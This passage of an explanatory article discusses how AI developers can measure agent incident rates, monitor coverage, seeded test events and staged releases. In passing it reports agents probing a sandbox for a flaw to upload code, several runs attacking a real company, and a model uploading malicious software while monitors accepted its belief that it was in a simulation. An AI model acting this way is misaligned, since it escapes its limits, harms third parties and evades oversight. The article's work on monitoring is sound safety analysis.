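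The calculation also assumes that monitored and unmonitored tasks were equally risky, which is unlikely. OpenAI, for example, began with high-risk uses and frontier training before extending its monitoring. Suppose the 30% of tasks monitored at first were three times as risky as the rest, and the mix of tasks stayed the same. The overall rate would have been about 1.07 per 10,000 before the fix and 0.96 after it, a reduction of 10% instead of 50%. The developer can avoid this error by comparing only the kinds of task it monitored in both periods.

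### What makes AI incidents harder to measure

AI developers replace their models every few months. The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and by late September Anthropic had released Opus 5.5. A network filter can stay in place when the model changes, but the effects of extra training may not carry over. By the time a developer has recorded enough incidents to judge whether the training worked, it may have withdrawn the model.

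Developers also make many changes at once. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI isolated untrusted code, restricted its networks, widened its monitoring and changed its training within weeks. If escapes become rarer, it will be hard to tell which change contributed most. The answer may not matter to the public, but a company needs it to decide which safeguards to keep, particularly as the monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

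People also give more capable models harder work. Suppose short tasks lead to one incident per 100,000 tasks and long tasks lead to ten. A fix halves both rates, but long tasks grow from 10% of tasks to 50%. The overall rate rises from 1.9 to 2.75 per 100,000, even though both kinds of task have become safer. A developer should therefore publish rates for each type of task, or calculate what the new overall rate would have been with the old mix of tasks.

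The same task can involve more risk with a newer model. OpenAI describes a model that spent an hour looking for a flaw in its sandbox so that it could upload its work to GitHub, a website for sharing code. Earlier models had given up on that step, possibly after a few minutes. Hours of agent activity may therefore be a better measure of exposure than tasks, just as flights are a better measure than miles for landing accidents.

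Copies of a model also tend to fail in the same way. Four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company because its name matched the fictional target's. If the 216 incidents in the invented example came in groups of four, there would be 54 groups, and the margin of error on the count would double, from about 13% to 27%. A developer can report both the number of agents involved and the number of separate episodes, so that one episode with many agents doesn't dominate the trend.

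### What makes them easier to measure

AI developers also have advantages over refineries. The most useful is a full record of what their agents did. A refinery can't use a new gas detector to find last year's leaks, but an AI developer can run this year's monitor on last year's transcripts. Using the same monitor for both periods makes it much more likely that the share of incidents caught is the same before and after the fix. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts shows that this is possible, though The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* points out that almost no other developer could search on that scale.

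Most developers could check a random sample of tasks from each period instead of every task. If incidents happen about once in 10,000 tasks, a sample of a million would contain about 100 incidents, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. However, the developer would have to keep the logs, and the method works less well for monitors that inspect a model's internal activity, which ordinary transcripts don't record.

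Developers can also insert harmless staged incidents, called *seeded test events*, into ordinary activity and count how many the monitor catches. In the invented example, the developer could then measure detection rates instead of guessing them. If it had seeded 40 events in each period and caught 20 in the first and 32 in the second, the 95% range for the reduction would be roughly 20% to 70%. A few hundred seeded events would narrow that range considerably.

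Seeded events have to resemble real ones, which is difficult when the real ones are surprising. Anthropic tested some of its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning, on incidents it had already found. The monitors would have missed an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library. The model had repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation, and the monitors treated this as true. A developer that seeded only obvious escapes would have overestimated how much the monitors could catch.

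Developers can also reverse software changes quickly. If incidents rise when a developer switches a new safeguard off for a week and fall when it is switched back on, the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence. This test is acceptable for a nuisance such as agents creating unwanted files, but not for anything that could seriously hurt people.

The best method is a *randomised staged release*. Developers often give a new version to a small share of customers first, and they can choose those customers by lottery. Customers with the old and new versions then use the product in the same weeks, so new uses, news coverage and other fixes affect both groups equally. In the invented example, a developer would need about 320,000 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the incident rate, assuming the old rate of two incidents per 10,000 tasks and the new monitoring. At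 3 million tasks a quarter, that would take less than three weeks, compared with five years for the trial of serious fires at depots described earlier.

The lottery should assign whole customers rather than single tasks, because agents working for one customer may share files or instructions. Monitoring also has to be the same in both groups. For an event that happens once in 100 million tasks, each group would need about 4.6 billion tasks, so even this design can't directly measure the effect of a fix on the rarest disasters.

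OpenAI's report on distressed users describes no such comparison. Deliberately keeping suicidal people on a model that the company believed was worse would have been hard to defend. But if it couldn't update everyone on the same day, it could have used a lottery to decide who got the new model first, without delaying anyone further. A staged release can't evaluate most of the fixes made after the 2026 agent incidents, because those incidents mainly happened in training and testing, before there were any customers to randomise.

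### What outside evaluators could check

Readers currently have to trust the developer's own figures, but evaluators working inside the company could check most of them. Anthropic's agreement with METR provides some of this access. METR can see transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The first term is eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. OpenAI gave METR narrower access to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and the scope of that investigation excluded whether the fixes had worked.

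An evaluator could first check exposure by comparing the reported number of tasks with computing or billing records. They should then check how much of the activity the safeguards covered. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in coverage that led Anthropic to correct an earlier risk report. Evaluators who don't find such gaps will attribute results to a safeguard that was absent from part of the activity.

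Evaluators could also design the seeded events and keep them secret from the monitoring staff. Reading random transcripts is less useful for rare incidents. By the rule of three, evaluators would have to read 30,000 unflagged transcripts without finding an incident to show that the monitor misses fewer than one incident per 10,000 of them. But random reading can reveal problems that are more common. METR (2026) found some minor misbehaviour by Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's own assessment had missed, and suspected that there was more.

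Finally, evaluators could classify a sample of incidents without knowing whether each happened before or after the fix. Staff who hope that a fix worked may otherwise be a little quicker to dismiss the later cases as harmless.

Developers have reasons not to publish all of this beyond the risks, already discussed, of lawsuits and of exposing sensitive details. Anthropic withheld most of its July transcripts to protect the organisations its models had attacked, and competitors could work out from the number of tasks how fast a developer's business is growing.

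These are good reasons to withhold transcripts but weaker reasons to withhold rates. A developer could set its rate in a starting quarter to 100 and publish later rates relative to that, as Norway's offshore regulator does with its weighted index. Competitors would not learn the number of tasks, and evaluators could confirm the calculation in private.

Developers' strongest reason for not wanting to publish incident counts may be that the most careful company would look the worst. A developer that searches 481 million transcripts will find more incidents than one that searches none, and journalists will compare the two totals. The comparison would be fairer if each developer published, alongside its count, the share of activity it monitored and the share of deliberately seeded events it caught. This would also give developers that don't search a reason to start.
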